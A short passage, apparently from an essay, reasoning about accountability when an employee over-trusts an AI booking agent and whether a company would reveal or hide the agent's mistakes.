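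Her later worry makes the earlier one harder to settle, because the employee can only ask who is responsible for a bad booking if she notices it, and she is less likely to check if she trusts her agent too much. A company that had to pay for such bookings would have a reason to make the agent's mistakes visible to her, unless it could save more money by hiding them.
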